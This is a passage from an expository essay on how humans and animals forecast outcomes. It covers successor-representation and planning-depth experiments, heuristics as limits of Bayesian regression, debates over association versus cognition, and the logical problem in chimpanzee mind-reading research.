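Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, gave people both kinds of revaluation test. Under each pure method, the results should be all-or-nothing. Russek and colleagues stress that a planner that has learned about the local change can choose correctly without further practice, whereas a model-free learner needs more practice however fast it learns.

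The 58 people in the first experiment each played 20 games with the same structure as the six-state example. They watched pictures appear in two three-step sequences, learned which sequence gave the larger reward, and marked on a sliding scale which starting picture they preferred. They then saw only the second and third pictures of each sequence. In eight games the rewards had swapped, in eight each second picture now led to the other sequence's third picture, and in four nothing had changed. They then rated the starting pictures again. The revaluation score was how far their preference had moved towards the starting picture that now led to the larger reward.

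Scores were higher after changed rewards than after changed transitions (t = 2.89). The t statistic is a difference divided by its standard error, and values beyond about 2 rarely arise by chance. Both changes had large effects relative to the control games, with a t of 10.14 for rewards and 9.05 for transitions. Preferences did not move reliably in either direction in the control games, so forgetting or careless answers cannot explain the adjustments.

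Dividing each figure by the square root of 58 expresses the effects in standard deviations across people. Changed rewards moved preferences by 1.33 standard deviations more than the control games did, and changed transitions by 1.19. The difference between the two kinds of change, standardized the same way, was 0.38. People therefore found it harder to adjust to changed transitions, but this difference was small compared with how much they adjusted to either change.

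None of the three methods predicts this pattern alone. Model-free learning predicts no adjustment in either case, planning predicts equal adjustment in both, and the successor representation predicts none after changed transitions. A mixture of model-free learning and planning also fails, because it can only scale both adjustments up or down together. Momennejad and colleagues fitted a weighted average of the successor representation and planning, which matched the scores. The match alone is not strong evidence, because the mixture has two adjustable numbers and there were only two average scores to match, apart from the control games, where it predicts no change.

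A planner that learned new steps more slowly than new rewards could also have produced the asymmetry. The second experiment tested this explanation with a third kind of change, policy revaluation. Players moved through a castle, choosing first between two middle rooms and then, from there, among end rooms with different rewards. In the policy condition, the end room that had held the smallest reward now held the largest. This changed the best choice in one of the middle rooms without changing any of the steps between rooms.

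Someone relying on a successor representation should miss this change when choosing in the first room. They had learned to avoid the poor end room, so it has little weight in their table, and even a large reward adds almost nothing when multiplied by that weight. A planner whose only weakness was learning new steps slowly should have no trouble, because only a reward had changed.

The analysis included 88 of the 115 online participants, because the other 27 had not learned the best choices in every game by the end of training. Each made a single test choice per condition. The odds of switching to the better option were about 2.2 times as high after a reward change as after a transition change, and 1.9 times as high as after a policy change. The policy and transition conditions did not differ reliably. In all three conditions, the odds of switching were at least ten times those in the control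 game. The result is evidence against the slow-learning planner and for a stored table of visits, though people again adjusted more than they could have with such a table alone.

### The 2026 studies

Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, ran a larger version with 520 people. The task had four routes through ten states, set in either a virtual bar or a virtual apartment. Half of the participants were high-risk drinkers, because the researchers suspected that heavy drinkers rely more on stored predictions of this kind, but they found no sign of this.

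People again adapted much better to changed rewards than to changed transitions, with odds of success about 25 times as high. In the apartment version, low-risk drinkers switched correctly after changed transitions no more often than they switched needlessly in the control game, so they showed no sign of the planning that seemed to help people in 2017. Unlike in 2017, people coped with the policy condition about as well as with an ordinary reward change, which a standard successor representation cannot do.

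Musial and colleagues consider two explanations. One is the planner that is slow to learn new steps, which the castle experiment had seemed to rule out. The other is a successor representation people built at the start, when four forced choices took everyone once along each route. This representation would give all routes equal weight, including the one people later avoided, so a new reward at the end of that route would count in full.

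The evidence leans towards the equal-weight table. When the researchers combined each explanation with some model-free learning, the best version of the table averaged 125.8 and the planner 130.9 on a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. People also chose faster after changed transitions (552 milliseconds on average) than after changed rewards (599). A planner should not be faster when it has to work through unfamiliar steps. However, Momennejad and colleagues found in 2017 that people were slower after changed transitions, and took this as a hint of planning. Musial and colleagues arrived at the equal-weight table only after the models they had planned to test failed, and they do not claim that people used exactly this strategy.

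At the end of each game in their experiment, people also stated how much reward they expected from each of the two opening choices. The main results were the same for these statements as for the choices people made. The asymmetry therefore affects the forecasts people report as well as those inferred from their choices.

People playing in the virtual bar relied somewhat more on model-free values than those in the apartment, whether or not they were high-risk drinkers. In the best-fitting mixture, the weight on the stored table was 0.63 in the bar and 0.69 in the apartment.

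The successor representation did less well in *Adaptive integration of model-based and model-free strategies in human reinforcement learning* (2026), where people learned mazes within arm's reach, either by sight and touch or by touch alone. The researchers tested two versions, one that learns its table from experience and one that computes it from separately learned steps. Across all ten trials, both explained people's behaviour less well than mixtures of model-free learning and planning did. People may build such tables only in some kinds of task.

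### Planning a few steps ahead

A forecaster can also simulate the near future and use a stored value for the rest. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, call this "plan-until-habit". With a planning depth of k steps, the value of the present state is

V(s₀) = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏV_stored(sₖ).

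The forecaster predicts the first k rewards step by step, and the last term is the stored, model-free value of the state where it stops. The behaviour is pure habit when k is 0, because only the stored value remains, and pure planning when k is large enough to reach the end of the game. Under this formula, habit and planning are the two limits of one method, much as some researchers treat simple heuristics as limits of Bayesian inference.

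To test whether people use intermediate planning depths, Keramati and colleagues used a game with enough steps to allow one. Players chose between two pictures, then between two more, and arrived at one of four end states. Only one end state held a point at a time, and the point moved about every five rounds. Each choice led to its usual next state 70% of the time and to another one 30% of the time. When the second choice had its less common result, players arrived at an end state they usually reached through the other half of the game.

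Suppose a player has just won a point. Whether the player should make the same first choice again depends on which steps were common or rare, and each depth gives a different answer:

| Steps on the winning round | Depth 0 (habit) | Depth 1 | Depth 2 (full planning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, common | repeat | repeat | repeat |
| Common, rare | repeat | repeat | switch |
| Rare, common | repeat | switch | switch |
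| Rare, rare | repeat | switch | repeat |

A player relying on habit repeats the choices that came before the point. A player who plans to a depth of 1 tries to return to the middle state that preceded the point, and ignores how the second step went. A full planner aims for the end state that held the point. If both steps were rare, the best route to that end state begins with the same first choice as before.

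The researchers measured depth-1 planning by adding the repetition rates for the two kinds of round that began with a common step and subtracting the rates for the two that began with a rare one. Habit gives zero on this measure because it repeats equally often in all four cases. Full planning also gives zero because it repeats in one of the two common cases and one of the two rare cases. Any mixture of the two must also give zero, so a positive result is evidence of an intermediate method rather than a blend.

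Thirty students played several hundred rounds each. Half had 2 seconds for each choice and half had 0.7 seconds. The 0.7-second group showed clear signs of both depth-1 and full planning, whether or not the previous round had won a point. The 2-second group showed stronger full planning, but its depth-1 planning was clear only after rounds that hadn't won a point.

In both groups, a mixture of depth-1 and depth-2 planning, with no pure habit, best explained the first choices. The hurried group relied more on depth 1. People who relied more on depth 1 for their first choice also relied more on habit for their second, when only one step remained to plan. The groups were small, but the direction of the effects fits the idea that people plan as far ahead as time allows.

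The result also rules out the simpler strategy of looking one step ahead and ignoring everything after it. The first step never earned a point, so a player using that strategy would have no reason to prefer either opening choice. Players must therefore use a stored value for the steps they don't simulate.

Neither limited planning nor the successor representation is simply closer to full planning, because they fail different tests. When the second steps of the six-state game are swapped, a learner with a planning depth of 1 looks ahead from state 1 to state 3 and uses the stored value there, which is now correctly 1, so it passes where the successor representation fails. If the rewards are swapped instead, and the learner finds out by being placed directly in states 5 and 6, the stored value of state 3 is out of date and the learner with a depth of 1 fails. The successor representation passes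 this test because it needs only the new rewards.

In the castle experiment, people began their extra rounds in the end rooms after a reward change. After a transition change, they also began some in the middle rooms. A planner with a depth of 1 could therefore have adapted to changed transitions but not to changed rewards. People did better with changed rewards, so limited depth alone cannot explain their results.

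### Replay before the choice

A learner can also do some of its computation after an experience and before a later choice. The computer scientist Richard Sutton used this idea in a family of algorithms called Dyna. A Dyna learner keeps model-free values. When idle, it updates them by replaying remembered steps, or generating steps from a learned model, and applying the temporal-difference rule as if those steps were happening.

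In the six-state game, a learner that has experienced either swap has a correct value of 1 for state 3 but an outdated value of 10 for state 1. Replaying the old step from state 1 to state 3, with a learning rate of 0.5, lowers V(1) from 10 to 5.5. A second replay lowers it to 3.25, and after ten replays it is within 0.01 of its correct value, 1. The learner then passes the revaluation test without having returned to state 1 or planned at the moment of choice.

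Success on a revaluation test shows that a learner combined two separate pieces of experience, but not when it did so. A Dyna learner that has replayed enough can pass without making a model-based forecast, because it used remembered steps to correct a stored number earlier and only looks that number up at the moment of choice. Learners without an explicit model can also come to imitate planning if they have practised on enough similar games.

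Brain imaging gives some evidence that people replay in this way. In *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Otto and colleagues (2018) scanned 24 people who played a thief looking for money in a series of buildings. Players first learned which way to go from the entrance. They then visited only the inner rooms. In half of the games, the money in those rooms had changed enough to make the other way from the entrance better. Players had rest periods away from the task and later chose again from the entrance, without being told how much their choice had earned.

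During rest, the researchers looked for patterns of brain activity that matched an earlier part of the game. People who showed stronger evidence of this replay were more likely to change their choice when the new amounts called for it. Replay was more likely in people whose brains had responded more strongly to surprising rewards. This fits a version of Dyna that saves computation by first replaying the steps that lead to a surprise, since their values are most likely to be wrong.

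In some games, rewards varied at random around a fixed average. These rewards surprised players without giving them a reason to change their choices, which helped the researchers separate replanning from a general reaction to surprise. The researchers measured replay but did not control it, so a third factor, such as interest in the game, might have increased both replay and replanning. They also cite earlier experiments in which interfering with rest periods affected how well people solved such tasks, which is more direct evidence that rest itself affects performance.

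### One intermediate method or a blend of two

The partial adjustment that Momennejad and colleagues found in 2017 has several possible explanations, and some of them predict the same averages. In the six-state game with swapped second steps, a successor representation gives state 1 a value of 10, and planning gives it a value of 1. A person who weights the two methods equally will value it at 5.5. A group in which half the people plan and half rely on the stored successor representation will also average 5.5.

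A single successor representation can also produce this number. If the agent replays the step from state 1 to state 3 once, with a learning rate of 0.5, the row for state 1 moves halfway towards the new path. M(1,5) and M(1,6) are then both 0.5, so V(1) is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5.

Individual scores could reveal the divided group, because they would cluster around 10 and 1 with few in between. The castle experiment could not show this, since each person made one choice per condition and could only switch or stay. A person who blends two methods is harder to distinguish from one with a half-updated table. If the reward in state 6 rises to 21, the blend gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 21 = 15.5, and so does the half-updated table. Changing the rewards further will not distinguish them, because both values are the same weighted sum of the same two rewards.

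The two explanations differ in when the planning happens. A person who blends the two methods has to plan during the choice, so time pressure should push the value of state 1 in the original test from 5.5 back towards 10. A person with a half-updated table has already done the work, so time pressure should make little difference, but a longer rest before the choice should bring the value closer to 1. Response times are less direct evidence, and so far they conflict, since people were slower after changed transitions in 2017 and faster in 2026.

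Keramati and colleagues varied the time available, and the balance between the two planning depths shifted as they expected. But the balance could shift gradually without a gradual scale inside each person, because someone who looks one step ahead on some rounds and two on others could produce the same averages as someone who weighs both depths on every round.

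## Whether association and inference lie on one scale, several or none

Varying the planning depth in one formula gives habit at one end and full planning at the other. Research on choosing between two options has produced another, equally exact scale. It runs from ordinary statistical regression, which gives each cue the weight that best fits past records, to simple rules that take very little from those records.

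### Counting cues and following the best one

Suppose a shipping agent must predict which of two ports, North or South, will have worse weather tomorrow. The barometer is lower in North, but the swell is heavier and the cloud thicker in South. The agent codes each cue as +1 if it points to North, −1 if it points to South and 0 if the ports are equal.

Tallying means counting the cues that favour each option and choosing the option with more. Here South wins by two to one. Take-the-best means checking the cues from most to least valid and following the first one that differs between the options. In this research, validity is the share of past comparisons that a cue got right, leaving out those in which the options were equal on it, rather than Brunswik's correlation. If the barometer pointed to the right port in 16 of 20 past comparisons, and the swell and the cloud in 12 each, the validities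 are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6. An agent using take-the-best therefore follows the barometer and chooses North.

Linear regression gives each cue a weight and adds up the weighted cues. If no two cues are correlated in the agent's records, each weight is the share of comparisons the cue got right minus the share it got wrong, which gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The sum is 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.2, which is positive, so regression also favours North.

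### From regression to tallying

Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, proved that both simple rules are limits of Bayesian models. In such a model, a prior states which cue weights are plausible before the forecaster has seen any records, and the records then revise it. Their model for tallying, the half-ridge model, builds on a standard method called ridge regression, which chooses the weights w that minimise

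Σᵢ(yᵢ − Σⱼwⱼxᵢⱼ)² + θΣⱼwⱼ².

In the agent's case, yᵢ is +1 if North had the worse weather in comparison i and −1 if South did, and xᵢⱼ is the code for cue j. The first part measures how badly the weights fit the records, and the second penalizes large weights. When θ is 0, this is ordinary regression. A larger θ pulls the weights towards zero, which makes them less sensitive to chance patterns in a small set of records.

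The penalty is equivalent to a prior in which each weight comes from a bell curve centred on zero. If the curve has standard deviation η and the errors have variance σ², then θ = σ²/η², so a narrower curve is a stronger prior. The half-ridge model also assumes that the forecaster already knows the direction of each cue, for example that a lower barometer reading never predicts better weather. It therefore keeps only the positive half of the curve.

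As η shrinks, the weights shrink too, but they also become more equal. For every cue, the distribution of w/η approaches half of a standard bell curve whatever the records contain, so its mean approaches √(2/π), about 0.80. The small size of the weights doesn't matter because only the sign of the weighted sum decides the choice, and with equal weights this is tallying.

For the agent's 20 comparisons, with an error variance of 0.56, the weights come out like this:

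| Standard deviation of the prior (η) | Barometer | Swell and cloud, each | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (flat prior) | 0.600 | 0.237 | North |
| 0.2 | 0.354 | 0.159 | North |
| 0.1 | 0.164 | 0.091 | South |
| 0.01 | 0.0088 | 0.0082 | South |

The barometer's weight falls from 2.5 times that of the swell to 1.07 times. At some value of η between 0.2 and 0.1, the swell and the cloud together begin to outweigh the barometer. More records can reverse this. With 200 comparisons in the same proportions and η at 0.1, the weights are 0.47 for the barometer and 0.16 for each of the others, so the choice returns to North. Under an infinitely strong prior, no number of records could change the choice.

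### Take-the-best as a limit

A stronger prior in the half-ridge model leads only to tallying. Parpart and colleagues also tried the lasso, a differently shaped penalty that tends to set many weights to zero and so might have singled out one cue. It too led to tallying when the cue directions were known.

They reached take-the-best through a second model, which restricts what the forecaster learns from correlations between cues. The model has one copy of the outcome for each cue. Every cue has a direct weight on its own copy and cross-weights on the others, and the prior penalises only the cross-weights. With no penalty, the forecast for each copy is the ordinary regression forecast. With an infinite penalty, the cross-weights are zero, so each copy's forecast uses only its own cue, and its strength depends only on that cue's validity. A forecaster who then follows the strongest forecast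 is using take-the-best.

The last step matters, because a forecaster who instead counted the signs of those forecasts would be tallying. The prior removes the correlations between cues, but how the forecaster combines the resulting forecasts determines which of the two rules is used.

### What the 20 datasets showed

Parpart and colleagues tested their models on 20 datasets that earlier researchers had used to compare simple rules with regression. In all 20, the half-ridge model predicted new comparisons best with a prior of intermediate strength, however many comparisons it had learned from. The second model also performed best with intermediate priors in every dataset.

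The regression end of the half-ridge scale did better than tallying. In these simulations the models were given the directions of the cues in advance, so regression could not get them wrong. When the models had to learn the directions, simple rules sometimes did better. In a dataset on house prices, take-the-best did better than regression after 20 training cases and worse after 100.

These peaks come from scoring many prior strengths on the test comparisons, whereas a forecaster has to settle on a strength beforehand. Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2022), in *Robust priors for regularized regression*, reduced the cost of choosing badly. They replaced the ridge penalty with

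θΣⱼ(wⱼ − wⱼ,prior)²,

which pulls the weights towards those of a simple rule instead of towards zero. On the same 20 datasets, with 50 training comparisons each, ordinary ridge regression did badly when the penalty was very large. The new versions did well at every strength, because the worst that a large penalty could do was turn them into tallying or take-the-best.

### When one cue is enough

Take-the-best gives the same choices as a full weighted sum when each cue outweighs all the less valid ones together, as with weights of 4, 2 and 1. The barometer's regression weight is 0.6, and the swell and the cloud have a combined weight of 0.4. So when the barometer differs between the ports, the agent can use it alone and make the same choice as with the weighted sum. Tallying also matches the weighted sum when the cues deserve equal weights.

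A one-cue rule can therefore produce good forecasts when the environment fits its assumption, and relying on a single cue is not in itself a shortcut.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from the success of simple rules. In passages that Parpart and colleagues quote, they write that "too much information and too much information processing can hurt", and that minds would gain nothing from complex strategies even if these took no effort. They argue that a flexible method fits both real patterns and accidents in the records. A rigid rule has a bias, but its forecasts vary less from one small sample to the next.

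Parpart and colleagues accept this account of why regression loses on small samples, but argue that regression gives the records too much weight and that a forecaster can correct this by reducing the weight instead of discarding the records. The intermediate models, which do this, outperformed those at both ends of the scale. The argument depends on a prior that suits the environment, and it leaves out the effort of computing the weights. It refutes the claim that ignoring information is best in principle, but tallying may still be a good choice for a forecaster with few records and no good way to choose a prior.

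### Many cues without simulation, and simulation with one cue

The scale from take-the-best to regression is different from the scale from stored values to simulation. The first describes how far past records may shape the weights on cues, and the second describes how much the forecaster works out when it needs a forecast. A forecaster can be high on one and low on the other, so take-the-best need not go with habit, nor regression with planning.

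Suppose a harbour office forecasts damage to boats by entering forty measurements each morning into a formula fitted to thirty years of records. A skipper looks only at the barometer, but reasons from its reading to the chance of a storm and then to the chance of damage. After a low reading, the probability of a storm is 0.659, and half of all storms damage boats, so the skipper's forecast is 0.33. On ordinary days, the office's forecasts will probably score better.

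Then the town builds a breakwater, so only one storm in ten will now damage boats. The skipper's next forecast after a low reading is 0.07. The office's formula will keep giving about 0.33 on average after low readings until the clerk has refitted it to enough new storms. The office ranks higher on one scale and the skipper on the other, so the two have no single ranking.

Real learners also combine many cues with little or no simulation. According to *What can associative learning do for planning?*, associative learning models in artificial intelligence have reached human skill at video games. Such a program can turn all the pixels on a screen into a learned value for each possible move without simulating the move's consequences.

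Much simpler associative learners take account of overlap between cues, which tallying and take-the-best both leave out. In an effect called blocking, an animal first learns that a light precedes a shock and then gets the light and a noise together before the shock. It learns less about the noise than it would have without the earlier training. Heyes (2012), in *Simple minds*, lists reports of blocking in insects, molluscs and flatworms as well as vertebrates. The standard explanation, the Rescorla–Wagner model, changes the strength V of each cue that is present by

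ΔV = α(outcome − sum of V for all cues present).

If the light already has a V of 1 and the shock counts as 1, the difference in brackets is zero when the noise first appears, so the noise gains no associative strength. Someone who calculated each cue's validity separately would give the noise a perfect score, because a shock always follows it. The animal's treatment of cues is therefore closer to regression than to take-the-best, although the model does not require the animal to look ahead.

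*Categorization* describes an influential theory of how people learn categories, in which an implicit, associative process responds to many features of an object at once, while an explicit process tests hypotheses about single features. The theory therefore pairs the associative end of one scale with the many-feature end of the other, which is less obvious than the reverse.

### The dispute over "associative" and "cognitive"

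Comparative psychologists, who study the minds of different species, have usually worked with two categories instead of a scale. Buckner (2011), in *Two Approaches to the Distinction between Cognition and ‘Mere Association’*, calls their method Standard Practice, in which they accept a cognitive explanation of an animal's behaviour only after carefully ruling out an associative one.

Some researchers distinguish association from inference by the kind of model used to describe them, with links and nodes for association and rules and propositions for inference. Others use tests, such as whether an animal can find a new short cut through a maze. Buckner argues that neither approach is enough without the other. Modellers can represent almost any inference in either format, and a test result does not show how the animal passed.

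In backward blocking, an animal learns that a light and a tone together precede food, and then gets food after the light alone. It later responds less to the tone, as if it had concluded that the light was the cause. Early associative models could not produce this effect because they changed only the associations of cues that were present, and the tone was absent when the light was trained alone. Later associative models could, so researchers turned to a harder version in which the two critical cues never appear together and only a third cue connects them.

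The Extended Comparator Hypothesis, which Denniston and colleagues proposed in 2001, also reproduces that version. It starts only from which cues and rewards have occurred together, but when the animal responds, the model compares the cue's association with the reward against the associations of other cues. Two critics, Penn and Povinelli, pointed out that it meets the usual criteria for both association and cognition. The model is easier to place on a scale of how much a forecaster computes when it needs a prediction. It stores simple links and does a moderate amount of computation with them.

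Buckner, in *A Property Cluster Theory of Cognition*, tries to save the distinction by defining cognition as a cluster of properties. He takes eight from the tests that comparative psychologists use:

- responding to the same cue differently in different contexts
- solving new problems quickly
- sorting things into classes with sharp boundaries
- learning abstract relations such as "same" and "different"
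- combining information from several senses
- stopping or reversing a learned response
- arranging items in an order
- forming expectations and noticing when events violate them.

A process need not have all eight to count as cognitive, but one or two are not enough. Animals learn very quickly to avoid a food that made them ill, but this learning links only tastes with nausea and is hard to suppress, so Buckner does not count it as cognitive. The test for ordering is more demanding. An animal learns to choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, and then must choose between B and D for the first time. Both have earned rewards equally often in training, so a consistent preference for B suggests that the animal has ordered the items.

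Buckner argues that cognition is a natural kind because some shared mechanism in the brain makes these properties occur together. He concedes that there is little direct evidence that they do, since most research groups specialise in one or two of the tests. If results on the eight tests were closely correlated across species, a single score for how cognitive an animal is would be a reasonable summary. If they were not, there might be as many as eight scales.

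Heyes puts less weight on where the line falls. She adopts the view that associative learning is itself cognitive because it operates on representations, though these are only simple traces of what the animal has sensed. She asks researchers to state rival explanations precisely enough that they predict different results. Her example is an experiment in which six chimpanzees chose between coloured tokens. One colour earned a piece of banana for the chooser alone, and the other earned a piece each for the chooser and a partner next door. The chimpanzees chose the second colour more often when a partner was present, and the experimenters took this as evidence that chimpanzees care about the needs of others.

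The banana came in paper that rustled loudly. Heyes suggests that the chimpanzees had come to like the sound because it preceded food, as Pavlov's dogs came to like the bell. A token that fed both animals produced two bursts of rustling instead of one. This explanation and concern for the partner both fit the results, including the absence of a preference when there was no partner to unwrap a banana. With a silent wrapper on the partner's banana, the preference should disappear if it depends on the sound but remain if it depends on concern for the partner.

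Heyes also rejects the custom of preferring the associative explanation when both explanations fit the evidence equally well. The custom goes back to an 1894 rule by the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan against crediting an animal with a higher mental faculty when a lower one would explain its behaviour. She finds that evolutionary arguments sometimes favour the higher explanation, for example when a species' close relatives have the ability in question. Simplicity does not settle the matter, because an explanation with fewer kinds of process may need more memory or more repetitions.

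Computational models are one way to get the precision Heyes asks for, since a program has to produce some definite behaviour. *The Future Is Computational Comparative Cognition* cites a survey in which only 75 of 319 animal behaviour researchers reported using them.

Voudouris (2025), in *Analogies And The Associative-Cognitive Distinction In Comparative Psychology*, argues that the two categories come from how researchers think up hypotheses. Some hypotheses begin as analogies with human psychology, others as analogies with the theory of associative learning. He defends this as a reasonable way to find ideas worth testing, but says the apparent division misdescribes a complex web of hypotheses. On his account, nobody has managed to define the distinction because the possible analogies are so varied. In *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealization* (2026), he argues that simplicity similarly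 helps researchers create hypotheses, as well as being a reason to prefer some of them.

If Voudouris is right, a hypothesis's label reflects its origin more than the process in the animal. That removes one reason to expect exactly two kinds of forecaster, but it does not show that the processes form a scale, because a web has no single direction.

### Evidence for separate learning systems

The strongest evidence against a smooth continuum comes from studies of how people learn categories. In a 2018 review, Smith and Church argued that associative learning and explicit reasoning are separate systems in the brain. They say the associative system strengthens a link between a stimulus and a response only if rewarding feedback follows promptly, whereas the explicit system can hold a rule in working memory until the feedback arrives. If so, delaying feedback should disable the associative system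 and leave the explicit one working, rather than shift the learner slightly along a scale.

Smith and colleagues tested this with rectangles of dots that varied in size and density. Some people learned categories that depended on size alone, while others learned categories with a diagonal boundary, which required combining size and density in a way that is hard to put into words. In each group, some people heard after each answer whether it was right, while the rest got feedback only after every six answers, with the tones for correct answers first, so they could not tell which tone belonged to which answer. Deferring the feedback impaired learning of the diagonal categories but not of the size rule.

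Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, found the same thing. Over the last 100 of 600 trials, deferred feedback reduced accuracy on the diagonal categories from 82% to 71%. Accuracy on the size rule was 85% with immediate feedback and 84% with deferred feedback.

A weakness of the comparison is that the size rule involves one dimension and the diagonal boundary two, so deferred feedback might impair learning of the diagonal boundary more simply because that task is harder. Le Pelley and colleagues had therefore used a rule with two parts, such as "short, upright lines belong in category A", and found that deferring feedback impaired learning of this rule as much as learning of a diagonal boundary. Edmunds and colleagues also replicated this result.

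But Le Pelley and colleagues had also replaced the dots with lines. When Edmunds and colleagues tried the two-part rule with dots, the difference between the systems seemed to return. Deferred feedback reduced accuracy on the diagonal categories from 84% to 70%, but accuracy on the two-part rule fell only from 76% to 72%, a drop that could have been due to chance. A replication at another university gave almost the same figures. The researchers conclude that neither a two-system nor a one-system theory easily explains why the kind of picture matters.

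Wills, Edmunds and colleagues (2019), in *Dissociable learning processes, associative theory, and testimonial reviews*, accuse Smith and Church of reviewing only the evidence that suits their conclusion. For example, people readily describe explicit strategies for the diagonal task, and single-process models can account for how they learn it. Wills and colleagues also consider the review's definition of associative learning too narrow.

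*Associations and Propositions*, by McLaren, Forrest and colleagues, reviews evidence beyond this task that people learn both by association and by reasoning with propositions. Any definition of a continuum should still work if they are right.

### What "continuum" has to mean

On each of several dimensions, there is a family of possible forecasting methods with the familiar pure methods at its ends, and some methods in between behave differently from both pure methods and from any random alternation between them. This claim is narrower than saying that every forecaster uses one mechanism to a greater or lesser degree, which separate systems would refute. It also doesn't require all forecasters to fall into one order, which the harbour office and the skipper do not.

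The half-ridge model meets this condition. With the agent's original 20 records and η at 0.1, the barometer always outweighs the swell alone but is always outweighed by the swell and the cloud together. Under regression, the barometer would outweigh the other cues in both cases. Under tallying, the first case would be a tie and the agent would have to guess. An agent who switched at random between regression and tallying would therefore sometimes give different answers to the same comparison, whereas the intermediate method always gives the same one. On the planning dimension, students in Keramati and colleagues' experiment behaved in a way that no blend of habit and full planning could produce.

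The parameter η can take any positive value, but planning depth increases in whole steps, so "graded" would often describe the dimensions more accurately than "continuous". The claim also doesn't require any animal or program to occupy every position. A person with two separate learning systems, for example, might occupy only two positions on a given dimension. A forecaster's position can also vary with the task and the time available.

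Anyone who calls one forecaster "more model-based" than another therefore has to say on which dimension and for which task. Neither of the two exact scales measures whether the forecaster represents causes.

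## First criterion: treating different cues as signs of one hidden state

A forecaster abstracts over cues by treating different cues as signs of one hidden state. Suppose one harbour master has learned separately what to do about a low barometer reading, an aching knee and a bank of dark cloud. Another takes all three as signs of low air pressure and bases decisions on the pressure. Both use cues, as any forecaster must to beat the base rate, and they may behave identically on familiar days, but only the second abstracts over cues. The most detailed argument about how to tell such forecasters apart comes from research on chimpanzees.

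### Seeing or line of gaze

In 1978, the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states such as wanting or seeing to others. Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, gives the example of a chimpanzee called Al, who notices that it is daylight, that Bert's eyes are open and that nothing stands between Bert and a predator. If Al has the concept of seeing, he infers a further fact from these conditions, that Bert sees the predator, and expects Bert to run. Without the concept, Al could still expect Bert to run whenever the same conditions hold. According to *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, it was clear by 1997 that apes predict what others will do from behavioural cues, and the dispute was about whether they understand the mental states behind those cues.

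In the best-known experiments, by Brian Hare and colleagues, chimpanzees competed for food. Andrews (2016), in *Snipping or Editing?*, describes how a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee entered a room from opposite sides. Dominant chimpanzees do not let subordinates take their food. In some trials, only the subordinate could see a piece of food. Subordinates went for such food and avoided food that the dominant could see or had watched someone hide. Hare and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees understand what others can see.

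Sceptics replied that a subordinate could do this by tracking the dominant's line of gaze, the unobstructed straight line from its eyes to the food. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk suggested that the chimpanzee might rely on who was present and facing the food. A philosophy lecture called *The Behaviour Reading Demon* states this as a rule. A rival will probably go after food if it was present and facing the food when the food arrived, and can get to it. Otherwise, it probably will not.

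The rule makes a wrong prediction when the dominant watched the food go into one place but missed its later move to another. Because the dominant was facing the food at first, the rule predicts that it will go after the food. A defender can fix this by amending the rule to cover only the food's latest move. Food that is smelly or lies at the end of a trail of grapes may need further exceptions, which a defender can always add.

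### The logical problem

Povinelli, Vonk and Derek Penn argued that this flexibility reflects a problem with the experiments, known as the logical problem. The philosopher Robert Lurz later developed their argument, which has four steps.

1. No animal can observe another's mental state directly, so an animal that attributes one must do so on the basis of observable signs.
2. The animal uses the attributed state to predict behaviour, so the signs must themselves be related to that behaviour.
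3. An animal that linked the signs directly to the behaviour, without attributing a mental state, would make the same prediction.
4. Every mind-reading hypothesis therefore has a behaviour-reading rival that predicts the same result, and the result cannot favour either.

In *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading*, Buckner describes Lurz's method for constructing the rival hypothesis. A sceptic takes the mind-reading hypothesis, identifies the observable grounds on which the animal would attribute the mental state, and replaces the state with those grounds. For example, "The dominant sees the food, so it will take it" becomes "the dominant has a line of gaze to the food, so it will take it".

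The first two steps are hard to deny. The third is less secure because it assumes the animal already has the direct link, which it must have learned or inherited. If a sign is new to the animal and unlike anything in its species' past, we have no reason to expect a direct link from it to any particular behaviour.

The argument would also apply far beyond chimpanzees. People recognise cows by how they look, sound and smell, so a sceptic could say that nobody has the concept of a cow, only a concept of things with that look, sound and smell. Anyone would mistake a horse for a cow if the disguise were good enough. Buckner therefore regards the logical problem as a case of an older philosophical one, which is how any mental representation can be about a distant thing when it always corresponds more closely to the nearby evidence. Sceptics about chimpanzees also need to solve that problem, or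 their argument rules out human concepts too.

### When a rival explanation has support

The fourth step assumes that a result supports every hypothesis it fits. In *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, Halina rejects this assumption using the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, one that would probably have shown a hypothesis to be false if it were false. Suppose a runner weighs 50 kg before and after a marathon, on the same scale, which detects only changes of a kilogram or more. The readings are good evidence that the runner did not lose over 5 kg. They also fit the claim that the runner did not lose over half a kilogram, but they are not good evidence for it, because the scale would have given the same readings after a loss of 800 grams.

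Halina argues that experiments like Hare's test mind-reading severely but do not test behaviour-reading at all. If subordinates had ignored what the dominant could see, that would have counted against mind-reading. Defenders of behaviour-reading can accept either result because they write the rule after seeing the result. Halina compares this to Mayo's example of a Texan who shoots at a board and then draws the target around the holes.

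A rival explanation can still weaken the evidence if it has independent support. For example, critics of one early experiment suggested that the dominant animal had started towards the food and frightened the subordinate away. Researchers already knew that subordinates react to dominants in this way, so it was worth running a control condition to test the suggestion. Halina says that a list of untested rules doesn't justify running one.

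This is a good answer to rules that sceptics invent after each experiment, but a weaker one to the line-of-gaze hypothesis, which anyone could have stated in advance. A chimpanzee that tracked only line of gaze would very probably have behaved as Hare's chimpanzees did, so by Halina's own standard the experiment was not a severe test of whether chimpanzees track anything more. A better test needs a situation in which the two kinds of forecaster would act differently.

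### Thirty links or eleven

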